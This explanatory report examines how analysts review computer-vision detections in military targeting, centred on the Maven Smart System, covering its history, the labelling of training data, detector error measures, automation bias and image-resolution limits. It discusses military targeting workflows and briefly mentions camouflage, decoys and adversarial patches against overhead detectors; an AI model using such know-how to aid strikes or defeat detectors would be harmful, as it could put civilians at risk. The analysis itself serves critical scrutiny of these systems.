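# Human review of military targets flagged by computer vision: what analysts can confirm or reject

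## How a flagged object becomes an approved target

In human review of machine-flagged targets, a person checks what a computer-vision model has marked in satellite or drone imagery before a military force acts on it. The model, or detector, finds objects in an image and assigns each one a class, such as tank, truck, building or person. Each detection consists of a box on the image, a class name and a confidence score, which is higher when the match is stronger. An analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the detection. An accepted detection is not yet a target. Several other people have to act before anyone may fire, and most of them work from what the analyst passed on.

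The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir built for the US military. It shows detections and other intelligence on one map and is used to move targets through approval. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes it as a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Public information about the system is still limited. Probasco deliberately left out the operational details. The fullest public description, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington research institute CSIS, is based on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documentation and a journalist's book, so much of what outsiders know about the screen is what Palantir and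 the military chose to show.

### One truck, from image to strike

Suppose a drone films an eight-wheeled truck parked in a farmyard with something long on its bed. The example is invented, but the steps below broadly follow Probasco's account of the US Army exercises in which soldiers and developers refined Maven, with gaps filled in from ordinary US targeting practice.

The detector processes the video and produces a box around the truck, the class name "missile launcher" and a score of 0.83. Before anyone acts, the software compares the score with a threshold and sends the detection to a reviewer only if the score is higher. If the threshold is 0.8, the truck appears on an analyst's screen, but if it is 0.9, the analyst will learn of the truck only by happening to watch that stretch of video. Maven marks potential targets with yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones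 in blue.

An intelligence analyst now does the label review, the check that the detection shows what its class name says. The analyst sees the truck in its box, its place on the map and whatever else covers the farmyard. That can be a lot: US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The analyst can zoom in, go back through earlier footage or look for a radar image of the same spot, and then approves or dismisses the detection. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the public how little handwork this takes. In a March 2026 demonstration, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes, he summed it up as "left click, right click, left click", after which the object "becomes a detection" and moves into a workflow. (Stanley's wording is loose. The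 detector's output is there before anybody clicks; what the clicks seem to create is an entry in the targeting process.)

Once the staff have identified an object, specialists in target development work out whether it is worth attacking and what an attack would involve. They find out which unit the launcher belongs to, what it has been doing, its exact coordinates and who lives in the farmhouse. They look at intercepted communications, written reports and older imagery, and put together a file on the target. In a 230-page manual on this work published in 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that carelessness at this stage can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies, as the Military.com article *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* notes.

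Target validation comes next. Staff officers, usually with a military lawyer, check the file against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. They have the file and the list of places the force may not strike, but they may well not have the video.

The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, sees the truck as one proposed target among others, with an assigned priority. In Maven, a recommendation algorithm also ranks the aircraft and launchers that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS reports that the user can then order the strike from the same interface. The firing unit receives a location and an order. After the strike, analysts study new imagery to judge what the weapon hit and what damage it did, and Maven can store their assessments. The imagery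 may reveal that the label was wrong, but a burnt-out truck does not always show what it was carrying.

Real headquarters merge these steps when time is short. The Army cell that Probasco describes had roughly 20 people, so one officer may well hold several of the roles. People along the chain still may not see the same things, because Maven adapts its interface and data to each user's role and clearance. Once the analyst has clicked, the label "missile launcher" stays attached to the truck. Unless somebody reopens the image, everyone later in the chain accepts that label, including the commander who approves the attack, even though the analyst may have looked at the image for only a few seconds.

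### Why the Pentagon built Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The project was originally meant to sort through surveillance video from drones. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the video was overwhelming the people who had to watch it. According to a Department of Defense news story, there were millions of hours of video, and the immediate goal was to detect 38 classes of object, chosen especially for the fight against the Islamic State.

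Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), an article on a speech by the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, called adding 1,000 more analysts neither realistic nor feasible. Precise military figures from that time are not public, but CSIS cites a commercial comparison from 2022, when the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

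At the time, teams of three analysts watched drone video and noted what happened in it. Shanahan's idea was that software would first find the stretches with activity and label what was there, so that analysts could spend more of their time confirming what it highlighted and less of it searching. In his demonstration, Stanley, who once led the project, gave another reason for using software: people who stare at screens for 16 hours get tired and distracted and miss things.

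Automatic flagging is a real gain if nobody would otherwise watch the footage, which was the case for much of the drone video. If the detector misses a launcher in that footage, the military is no worse off than before. But where an analyst used to watch the whole video and now looks only at the boxes, nobody sees what the detector leaves unmarked. The fatigue argument is also incomplete, because confirming boxes all day is screen work too, and whether people do it more attentively than they search needs to be measured.

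A second problem was that sensors fed separate systems that did not exchange data, so analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven from 2017 to 2021, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The single map addresses this problem, and it probably explains as much of Maven's popularity as the detectors do.

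### From drone video to a permanent programme

Early reports of how well the detectors worked conflict. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from intelligence users in the fight against the Islamic State. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes a rougher start. It reviews *Project Maven*, a book for which the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed hundreds of people. The Project Maven team got its algorithms to special operators in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the operators found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the operators came to see some value in the algorithms, although more than half of the detections were wrong. Different units may have had different experiences, but the Somalia account is more detailed than the reported praise.

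In 2018, employees of Google, an early contractor on Project Maven, protested against the company's involvement, and Google decided not to renew its contract. That year Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a display made for Maven. Until then, users had fed the detections into whatever video viewer they already had. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

The larger change came in 2020, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting. Probasco describes this as a shift from intelligence analysis to artillery, and her interviewees said it set the two communities at odds, partly over money. An analyst who confirms a truck for an intelligence summary can correct the summary the next day, but in a targeting cell the same confirmation starts a request to destroy the truck. From 2022 the corps used Maven to help Ukraine, passing it "points of interest",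 which were packages with a time stamp, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The corps used this euphemism to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting Russia directly.

Around 2022 the Pentagon also began to split the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, took the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office took the licences for the Smart System and its text functions. In 2023 the NGA's share became a "program of record", an acquisition programme with its own place in the defence budget. Palantir received a contract for the Smart System in May 2024 worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

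On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Smart System also become a program of record by the end of September, and moved its oversight from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. By then every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Permanent status affects review at least through training. Probasco said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that formal training had been missing because Maven was not a program of record. A former senior defence official saw a risk in the same article that the military could start to run its targeting from the platform, which until now had produced candidates for people to review.

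Use of the system has since grown faster than its administrative transition has progressed. NATO, which bought its own version in 2025, brought it to full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026). That summer, the Pentagon appointed an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, as program director (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*). An official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*) that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by 22 September. Harper mentions the end-of-September deadline for the transition but does not report that it was complete. A licence that took effect on 1 October opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

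Language models were added later and do a different job from the detectors. CSIS describes tools that let users question the data in plain English, work through uploaded documents and get proposed courses of action. A former NGA technology chief told Manson that such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. If nobody has reviewed those detections, their errors become part of the patterns. Anthropic's Claude was the first model in this role. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract language that would have allowed "any lawful use", and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which models would replace Claude.

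### The human in the loop

Officials and critics both describe Maven as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot complete some step until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The term "in the loop" doesn't specify how carefully the person must check. It covers an analyst who spends an hour on the farmyard truck as well as the officer in Manson's book, quoted by Kraus, who rapidly agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence covers speed and staffing and includes no count of reviewers' errors.

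Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. In the first, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts a box labeled "missile launcher" around an irrigation pipe on a truck. In the second, a person misses something the machine did not flag. For example, a real launcher stands under the trees at the edge of the same frame without a box, and the analyst, who would have found it in an unmarked image, moves on to the next detection. Unlike the first error, this one leaves no click for an auditor to find.

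Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than their own judgement. Not every rejection is algorithm aversion. The operators in Somalia who unplugged a detector that was wrong more often than right may have judged it well, and Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that algorithms had become less accurate and switched them off, which she considers justified scepticism. A long run of accepted detections is likewise ambiguous, because it can come from an attentive analyst using an excellent detector or a bored analyst using a poor one. To tell which, someone has to find out independently what the objects were.

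Even that would settle only whether the label is right, not whether the labelled object may lawfully be attacked. The truck may be a missile launcher and still be off limits because the army that owns it has surrendered, or because an attack would kill too many people in the farmhouse. It may also be a lawful target despite a wrong label, for example if the long object turns out to be a bridge section for an armoured column. The pixels inside the box are evidence about the label, but to judge whether an attack would be lawful, the staff need to know whose truck it is, what it is being used for and who is nearby. Most of that information lies outside the box.

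## How detectors are trained on labelled images, and how they err

A detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the detector on images in which people have already boxed and named the objects. The detector can only use names from a list drawn up before the drone flies, and it tends to repeat the labellers' errors because the training procedure treats every label as correct.

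Most military training images are secret, but they are presumably labelled in much the same way as open datasets of overhead images, whose makers have published their procedures. The two best-known open datasets are xView and DOTA. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes about a million labelled objects in satellite images that cover 1,400 square kilometres. The NGA and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental assembled that set for national security as well as disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). DOTA is larger, with 1,793,658 objects in 11,268 satellite and aircraft images, according to *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021).

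### Choosing classes and drawing boxes

Developers first choose the classes a detector will be trained to recognise. The xView team cut a wide initial selection to 60, most of them arranged as parents and children: "truck" is a parent class, and "pickup truck" and "cargo truck" are among its children. Ding and colleagues chose 18 classes for DOTA by how often the objects occur and how useful they are to find. Neither list contains a missile launcher, so a detector trained on xView could at best label the farmyard truck as some kind of truck. A military list would include launchers but would still lack some classes. If it has no class for farm vehicles that carry irrigation pipe, the detector will either leave such a vehicle unmarked or assign it to the class with the highest score, which may well be "missile launcher".

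Each xView labeller searched one square kilometre at a time and drew boxes around every object of one general category, skipping objects that were less than about 20 percent visible. Labellers used a specific child class, such as "cargo truck", only when they were sure of it, so an ambiguous cargo truck was labelled with the parent class, "truck". This avoids guesses, but it probably leaves the child classes with the clearer examples, and a detector trained on those will meet harder ones in use.

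The way a box is drawn affects how much background it includes. The sides of xView's boxes are parallel to the edges of the image. At its resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, a truck 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 40 by 10 pixels, or 400 pixels. If the truck is parked diagonally, the smallest upright box around it contains 1,250 pixels, and more than two-thirds of them show the ground around the truck. DOTA's labellers avoided this by clicking on the four corners of each object, so that the box lines up with the object.

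### Checking the labellers

In the xView project, labellers reviewed each other's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unfinished images. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, then labelled six sample squares from each batch and compared the results. A batch passed if at least 75 percent of its boxes matched an expert's box and it contained at least 95 percent of the objects the experts had marked. The project could therefore accept a sample in which up to a quarter of the boxes matched none of the experts' boxes, though some of these presumably marked real objects and were drawn a little differently.

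Another check is to give several people the same image. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images, used three to nine labellers per image and took the majority's class name. Individual labellers agreed with that consensus about 87 percent of the time. The project also reports a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.86. Kappa corrects for chance by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) applies a related statistic to overhead video, for which professional labellers and online crowd workers drew boxes around objects in the same frames.

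Agreement scores measure only how consistent labellers are with each other. If five labellers all mistake a water tanker for a fuel tanker, they agree perfectly but the label is wrong. Measuring correctness requires a reference more accurate than the labellers' own judgments.

For *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked 24 geoinformatics students to mark small solar panels in aerial images of the Negev desert, then compared the marks with a reference version that several experts had fully agreed on. The students missed panels more often than they marked things that were not panels. This held for individuals and teams, and for dense and sparse scenes. A larger share of the marks was wrong where the panels were spread over 4 square kilometres instead of 0.15.

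Half of the students worked in teams of three whose members voted independently. In the other teams, one student marked the image and two more reviewed it in turn, which is closer to how an intelligence staff works. Independent voting produced fewer false marks. The two procedures did not differ significantly in how many panels they found, so sequential review had no measurable advantage in recovering panels the first student had missed. Only four teams used each procedure, so this is weak evidence. The finding that six students with professional labelling experience did no better than the rest is also weak evidence.

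### Training and testing

In training, a program runs the detector on a labelled image, and the detector outputs boxes, class names and scores. A formula called the loss function calculates a single number that measures how much this output differs from the people's labels. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the number, and repeats this with the next images. In ordinary training, an object that nobody boxed counts as background. If the detector boxes it anyway, the loss goes up, and the next adjustment makes the detector less likely to find such objects.

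Developers test a detector on labelled images that were kept out of its training. Lam and colleagues trained on 70 percent of the xView satellite images and tested on the other 30 percent. This kind of test shows whether a detector has merely memorised its training images, but it can't reveal errors common to both sets, since the same people labelled them by the same rules and the images came from the same satellites.

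To score the test, a program matches detections to labelled objects by measuring how much their boxes overlap. The measure, called intersection over union (IoU), is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A common rule counts a detection as correct if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5.

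Suppose the earlier truck, 40 by 10 pixels, is parked parallel to the image edge, and the detector draws a box of the right size but shifted 3 pixels across the truck's width. The two boxes share 280 pixels and cover 520 in total, so the IoU is 0.54 and the detection counts. With a shift of 4 pixels, or 1.2 metres on the ground, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the program records both a false alarm and a miss, although any analyst would say the detector had found the truck. The same 4-pixel shift on a building of 100 by 100 pixels gives an IoU of 0.92. People don't draw boxes that precisely either. For *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), seven experts boxed the same two objects throughout a driving scene, and the boxes varied between experts and between frames boxed by the same expert.

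### Precision, recall and the threshold

Once detections have been matched to real objects, precision is the fraction of detections that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector found.

Suppose a test set contains five missile launchers, and the detector draws eight boxes with that class name. In order of confidence, the scores are 0.96 (correct), 0.91 (correct), 0.82 (wrong), 0.74 (correct), 0.61 (wrong), 0.52 (wrong), 0.45 (correct) and 0.30 (wrong). The detector never finds the fifth launcher. What a reviewer would see depends on the threshold:

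| Threshold | Boxes shown | Correct | False alarms | Launchers missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 57% | 80% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the reviewer sees only launchers and may come to think the detector is excellent, even though three of the five launchers are not shown. At 0.40, only one is missing, but the reviewer has to reject three of the seven boxes. No threshold avoids both missed launchers and false detections, and none reveals the fifth launcher. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding which errors a force prefers to accept, even if a software engineer makes the choice. The discussion of the theory of review covers how the rarity of real targets affects precision.

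Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The simplest version averages the precision at each point in the ranking where the detector finds another real object, counting zero for every object it never finds. In the example, these values are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/7 and 0, so the AP is 0.66. Official scoring programs smooth the curve in slightly different ways, and some also average over stricter IoU requirements, so AP figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over all classes.

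The early detectors in Somalia that Kraus describes had a precision below 50 percent. Their recall is unknown, because it can't be calculated from the boxes on the screen alone. Someone would also have to search the footage for objects the detector missed.

### Rare and tiny objects

Lam and colleagues trained three versions of one detector on xView. The best reached a mAP of 0.26, but scores varied widely by class: 0.67 for passenger and cargo planes, 0.58 for helicopters, 0.55 for buildings, under 0.10 for cargo trucks, and less than 0.01 for pickup trucks and for huts and tents. These results are from 2018, from a detector that trained for a week, so they don't show how well current systems perform. The differences between classes are more informative. Planes are large and usually stand on plain runways. Pickup trucks are small, appear against all sorts of backgrounds and look a lot like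 other vehicles, and more than a thousand labelled examples were not enough to overcome these difficulties. Small cars, the second most numerous class, also scored lower than some rarer but larger objects.

Small objects are a general difficulty in overhead images. In DOTA, 77 percent of objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high, compared with 14 percent in Pascal VOC, a widely used set of everyday photographs. The number of examples per class also varies widely. DOTA has 1,235,658 small vehicles, which are 69 percent of its objects, but only 893 helicopters and 611 helipads. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same imbalance in xView, with hundreds of thousands of examples in the most common classes and under 1,000 in the rarest.

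The shortage of examples is likely to be worse for military classes. An army can photograph its own trucks from every side and in every season, but it may have only a handful of images of an opponent's newest launcher. Having few examples makes a class harder to test as well as to learn. Lam and colleagues made sure that each part of xView contained at least five objects of every class. With five test objects, one chance hit or miss changes recall by 20 percentage points.

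### Objects that nobody labelled

The most common fault in labelled data seems to be missing boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers relabel all or part of four well-known sets of ground-level images. The number of labelled objects rose by 5 percent in Cityscapes, 9 percent in Pascal VOC, 40 percent in COCO and 60 percent in KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. Wrong class names were much less common, affecting roughly 1 to 4 percent of the objects that experts checked. Ding and colleagues also mention missing boxes in DOTA, which they attribute to tiny objects, but they consider the number small enough to ignore. They may be right, but the figures from street scenes give some reason for doubt, because objects there are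 generally easier to see than in aerial images.

Relabelling the same test images changed the detectors' scores. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from an AP of 78.5 percent on those labels to 27.3 percent on the new ones, while Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Part of the drop comes from a difference in definition, since the original KITTI project deliberately excluded certain regions and Penquitt and colleagues labelled everything visible. Still, the reversal probably happened because RT-DETR-L had been trained to ignore what the first labellers ignored, and the original test rewarded it for that. On COCO, where the original labels did not exclude regions on that scale, the two detectors lost only about 5 points each.

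Missing labels also make some correct detections look wrong. Penquitt and colleagues ranked Grounding DINO's apparent false alarms on KITTI by confidence and took those above the best cut-off. Of these, 57 percent were due to faults in the original labels. On COCO, the figure was 38 percent.

### New terrain, bad weather and deception

A detector can do well on held-out images and still fail in the field because images there differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. According to the 2022 study of overhead detectors, a model trained on xView should work well from very high altitude but probably poorly at closer range, which would make it unsuitable for much drone video. Maven's developers faced the opposite shift, because they started with drone footage and did not begin training models on satellite photographs until 2020.

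Weather alone can cause a shift. In the Army exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that an algorithm still worked but did worse as conditions changed. The developers then improved it for a range of weather as part of a 90-day cycle of development and testing. This is encouraging, but the soldiers had engineers at hand, and on a practice range someone usually knows where the vehicles are. In a war, the first sign of a shift may be a rise in false alarms or in misses, and reviewers can see only the false alarms.

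The way people collect images produces a less obvious shift. The xView team searched by hand for places that contained the objects it wanted. DOTA's Google Earth images were also chosen because they contained objects, and those objects cover 3.7 percent of the image area. The figure is 0.3 percent in DOTA's large Chinese satellite images, which are closer to what a user would receive. A detector trained and tested mainly on busy airfields and harbours has had comparatively little exposure to empty fields, sheds and scrap heaps, where many false alarms can occur.

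One answer is to retrain quickly. The NGA has a system for making new models in the field, and its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in a speech that training takes hours or days instead of months (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Faster retraining should help with new terrain, but it leaves far less time for the kind of label checking that xView went through and probably means smaller test sets.

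Opponents deliberately make scenes differ from the training images. Camouflage is meant to make a real launcher look like background so that the detector misses it, while a decoy is meant to cause a false alarm. Researchers have also tested physical patterns designed specifically to mislead overhead detectors. Ordinary test results are a poor guide to how a detector will handle these tactics, because an enemy, unlike the weather, adapts to the detector.

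### What the confidence score means

The detector gave the farmyard truck a score of 0.83. This means an 83 percent chance that the truck is a missile launcher only if someone has calibrated the detector, that is, checked that about 83 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. If only 55 are, the detector is overconfident. Developers can correct this by collecting many detections whose truth they know and fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. The correction holds only for images like the ones they used. Detections scored 0.83 might be correct 83 times in 100 on the test images but only 30 times in 100 after the force moves to a province full of irrigation equipment, and the screen would still show 0.83.

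A high benchmark score does not show that a detector's confidence scores are sensible. Penquitt and colleagues had at least 11 people name each object and compared the spread of their answers with the detector's scores. If people split 60 to 40 between "truck" and "bus" and the detector gives 95 to 5, the two distributions differ by 35 percentage points. For correctly located objects in COCO, the average difference ranged from about 25 points for one detector to 75 for another, even though the researchers had first calibrated the detectors that needed it. This difference had almost no correlation with AP. A detector that is good at finding objects may therefore be poor at indicating which ones a person would find doubtful, where a reviewer would most want a warning.

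### Military labelling and accreditation

Most public information about military labelling concerns quantities. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images for Project Maven's first training sets, and the project expected to reach a million within weeks. The later training data reportedly included at least 4 million labelled images of military objects such as warships. In September 2024, the NGA was planning a $700 million data-labelling competition (Federal News Network, 2024), and in November 2025 it awarded an open-ended contract to Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company.

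These large numbers show that people still do much of the work. They don't show how many of the 4 million images contain launchers, what terrain the launchers are in, or how often two labellers agreed on them. If the open datasets are a guide, a few common classes could account for most of the labels.

In August 2024, the NGA also began to accredit models through a programme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. GEOINT is the intelligence community's word for intelligence from imagery and maps. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of how a programme develops and tests its models. Whitworth tied the programme to positive identification, the requirement to know what one is attacking, and said that good models help avoid having to make "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation" (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize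 computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The agency also set up training for people who write or use such software, which ends with a pledge to use it responsibly.

By May 2025, the NGA had accredited two models, one of them in use in its part of Maven, and had settled criteria for a model card, a standard document that describes a model. Accreditation is useful because someone outside the development team asks how the labels and tests were produced. But it examines the method, and a sound method can still give poor results in a new place. In the same speech, Whitworth illustrated Maven's progress by saying that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80 percent in a year. Precision and recall by class would be more useful to a reviewer, but the NGA has not included them in its public announcements.

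### When confirmations become training data

Whitworth also spoke of "millions of detects" a day. Each one that a reviewer accepts or rejects could become a new label at no extra cost. It is unclear from public sources how far Maven's developers use reviewers' decisions this way, but for new terrain, recent confirmations may be the only labels available.

When reviewers' decisions are used as training labels, their mistakes affect the next detector. If a hurried analyst accepts a box that marks an irrigation pipe as a missile launcher, the image enters the next training set with that label. The retrained detector gives similar pipes higher scores, so more of them pass the threshold, and the next analyst sees a higher score beside the box. Wrongly rejecting a real launcher labels it as background, which lowers the scores of similar launchers.

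People also tend to accept a name that has already been proposed. Penquitt and colleagues had workers name the same objects with and without a proposed class on display. Showing a class raised its share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and by 7 for the everyday objects in Pascal VOC, but there was no such effect for the street scenes in KITTI. This suggests that proposals have the most influence where objects are hard to tell apart. The workers were not intelligence analysts, but analysts also face objects that are hard to tell apart, such as vehicles of 40 by 10 pixels.

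Objects that the detector never flagged are a bigger problem, because judging the boxes, however carefully, cannot add them. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers. The detector finds 60 of them and draws 10 false boxes, and the reviewers accept all 70. The detector's true precision is 86 percent and its true recall is 60 percent. If the 70 accepted boxes become the labels for the next test, a new detector that produces the same 70 boxes will score 100 percent on both. One that also finds 20 of the missed launchers will seem to have produced 20 false alarms. In training, the 40 launchers that nobody marked count as background, so the next version may get worse at finding them while its test results look perfect.

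Some labelling projects build part of this loop into their procedure. The labellers of *BMD-45* started with boxes drawn by software, which they could move or add to, but they did not delete any. Penquitt and colleagues searched more thoroughly, with three rounds in which workers added objects that had been overlooked earlier. Expert checks still found that between 4 and 12 percent of the visible objects were missing from the finished labels. To keep a military training set from repeating the detector's omissions, people would have to search some of the images without the detector's boxes.

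### What a reviewer can take from a benchmark score

A benchmark is most useful before review begins, when somebody has to choose between detectors. If two detectors are tested on the same well-labelled images, the one that scores higher will often do better on other images too, although the reversal on KITTI shows that even this comparison can depend on what the labellers left out. Scores by class can also help analysts during review, because an analyst who knows that a detector does well on aircraft and badly on trucks has a reason to spend more time on the trucks.

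An analyst can learn almost nothing about the box in the farmyard from a mAP of, say, 0.60. The score averages over classes, most of which are not launchers, and over thresholds, only one of which is in use. It was measured on images of other places, often in better weather, and against labels that leave out whatever the labellers missed. The analyst can't convert it into the probability that this truck is a launcher, or into the number of launchers the detector missed.

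Figures from the same region and sensor would help analysts. One is how many of the last hundred boxes labelled "missile launcher", with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, turned out to be launchers. Another is how many launchers the detector missed, which someone can count by searching a sample of the footage where it drew no boxes. Both figures require finding out what the objects really were, and sometimes another look at the same image won't settle that.

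## What a reviewer can and cannot check from an image

Calling an object a target involves at least seven claims, and label review covers only two of them: that an object is there and that it belongs to the named class. An analyst who accepts the box around the farmyard truck therefore confirms only that a missile launcher is there. The commander who orders the strike also relies on the other claims, including that the launcher belongs to the enemy and that it will still be in the farmyard when the weapon arrives.

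| Claim | Evidence that settles it | Who usually holds the evidence | What the image alone allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object is there | The image, or a second look with another sensor | Image analyst | Confirmation or rejection, unless something hides the object |
| It is of the named class | Features that similar objects lack; radar or radio signals | Image and signals analysts | Confirmation or rejection if the features are large enough to see; otherwise neither |
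| It belongs to the enemy | Markings, positions of friendly units, intercepts, where it came from | Operations staff, signals analysts | Usually neither; clear markings may allow either |
| It serves a military purpose | For a weapon, its class; for a house or car, observation over time, intercepts, informants | Target developers | For a weapon, the same as for its class; for a house or car, usually neither |
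| All this is still so | New imagery, an unbroken track | Whoever controls the sensors | Rejection if a new image shows a change; confirmation only of what is visible at that moment |
| No civilians are close by | Live video, daily routines, population data | Target developers, collateral damage specialists | Rejection if civilians are visible; never confirmation, because roofs hide people |
| An attack is permitted | All of the above, the law, the commander's orders, the weapon's expected effects | Commander and military lawyer | At most rejection, for example if the crew is visibly surrendering |

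A reviewer can more easily find reason in an image to stop an attack than to justify one. A child crossing the yard shows that civilians are nearby, but an empty yard doesn't show that there are none, because a family may be indoors.

Small doubts about each claim also add up. Suppose the staff are 95 percent sure that an object is there, and 95 percent sure of each of the next four claims if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent.

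### How much detail a label needs

John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army in the 1950s, developed the best-known method for estimating what people can make out in an image. He showed observers military vehicles through viewing devices and increased the distance until they could barely tell what they were looking at. He then put a pattern of dark and light bars in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could only just see them as separate. This gave him the number of cycles (pairs of one dark and one light bar) that fitted across the vehicle's smallest dimension.

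*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists Johnson's results. For a 50 percent chance of success, observers needed 1 cycle to notice an object of military significance, 1.4 to see which way it was facing, 4 (plus or minus 0.8) to recognise its type, such as tank or truck, and 6.4 (plus or minus 1.5) to identify the model.

In a digital image, a cycle takes up at least two pixels, so the truck's width of 3 metres, or 10 pixels at 30 centimetres each, spans 5 cycles. By Johnson's values that is enough to recognise the truck's type but not to identify the model. Since his values are for a 50 percent chance, "enough" is a weak word here. A later equation gives the probability P for other numbers of cycles:

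P = x^E / (1 + x^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7x

Here x is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for a 50 percent chance. For recognising the truck's type, x is 5/4, or 1.25, which gives a 69 percent chance of success. Observers would therefore fail almost one time in three, even though the resolution meets the criterion. For identifying the model, x is 5/6.4, or 0.78, which gives a 31 percent chance of success.

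The result also depends on how one measures the vehicle's size. Later US Army models use the geometric mean of its two visible dimensions, and require 3 cycles for recognition and 6 for identification. If the truck is 12 metres long and 3 metres wide, the geometric mean is 6 metres, or 10 cycles. The equation now gives an 88 percent chance of identifying the truck's model from the same image.

This figure is probably far too optimistic for a satellite view. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) notes that many vehicle tests used side or slanting views, in which observers could rely largely on the outline. In tests with views from directly above, they had to use details inside the outline. In one such study, observers needed about 30 scan lines across a tank, and at least 45 across other vehicles such as trucks and engineering equipment, to score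 above 90 percent. Leachtenauer converts these figures to 13 to 26 lines for a 50 percent score. The farmyard truck has 10 lines if one pixel counts as one line, which is only a rough equivalence.

It may be more useful to ask which feature distinguishes a launcher from similar vehicles and how large that feature is. Leachtenauer and a colleague had people answer questions about details in aerial photographs, such as the number of engines on an aircraft, and concluded that one to two cycles had to fit across the detail. A cycle spans two pixels, so at 30 centimetres per pixel the detail must be 60 to 120 centimetres wide. An analyst therefore has a fair chance of telling a launcher from a pipe carrier by a cradle two metres wide, but can't settle the matter from this image if the only difference is a 30-centimetre hinge.

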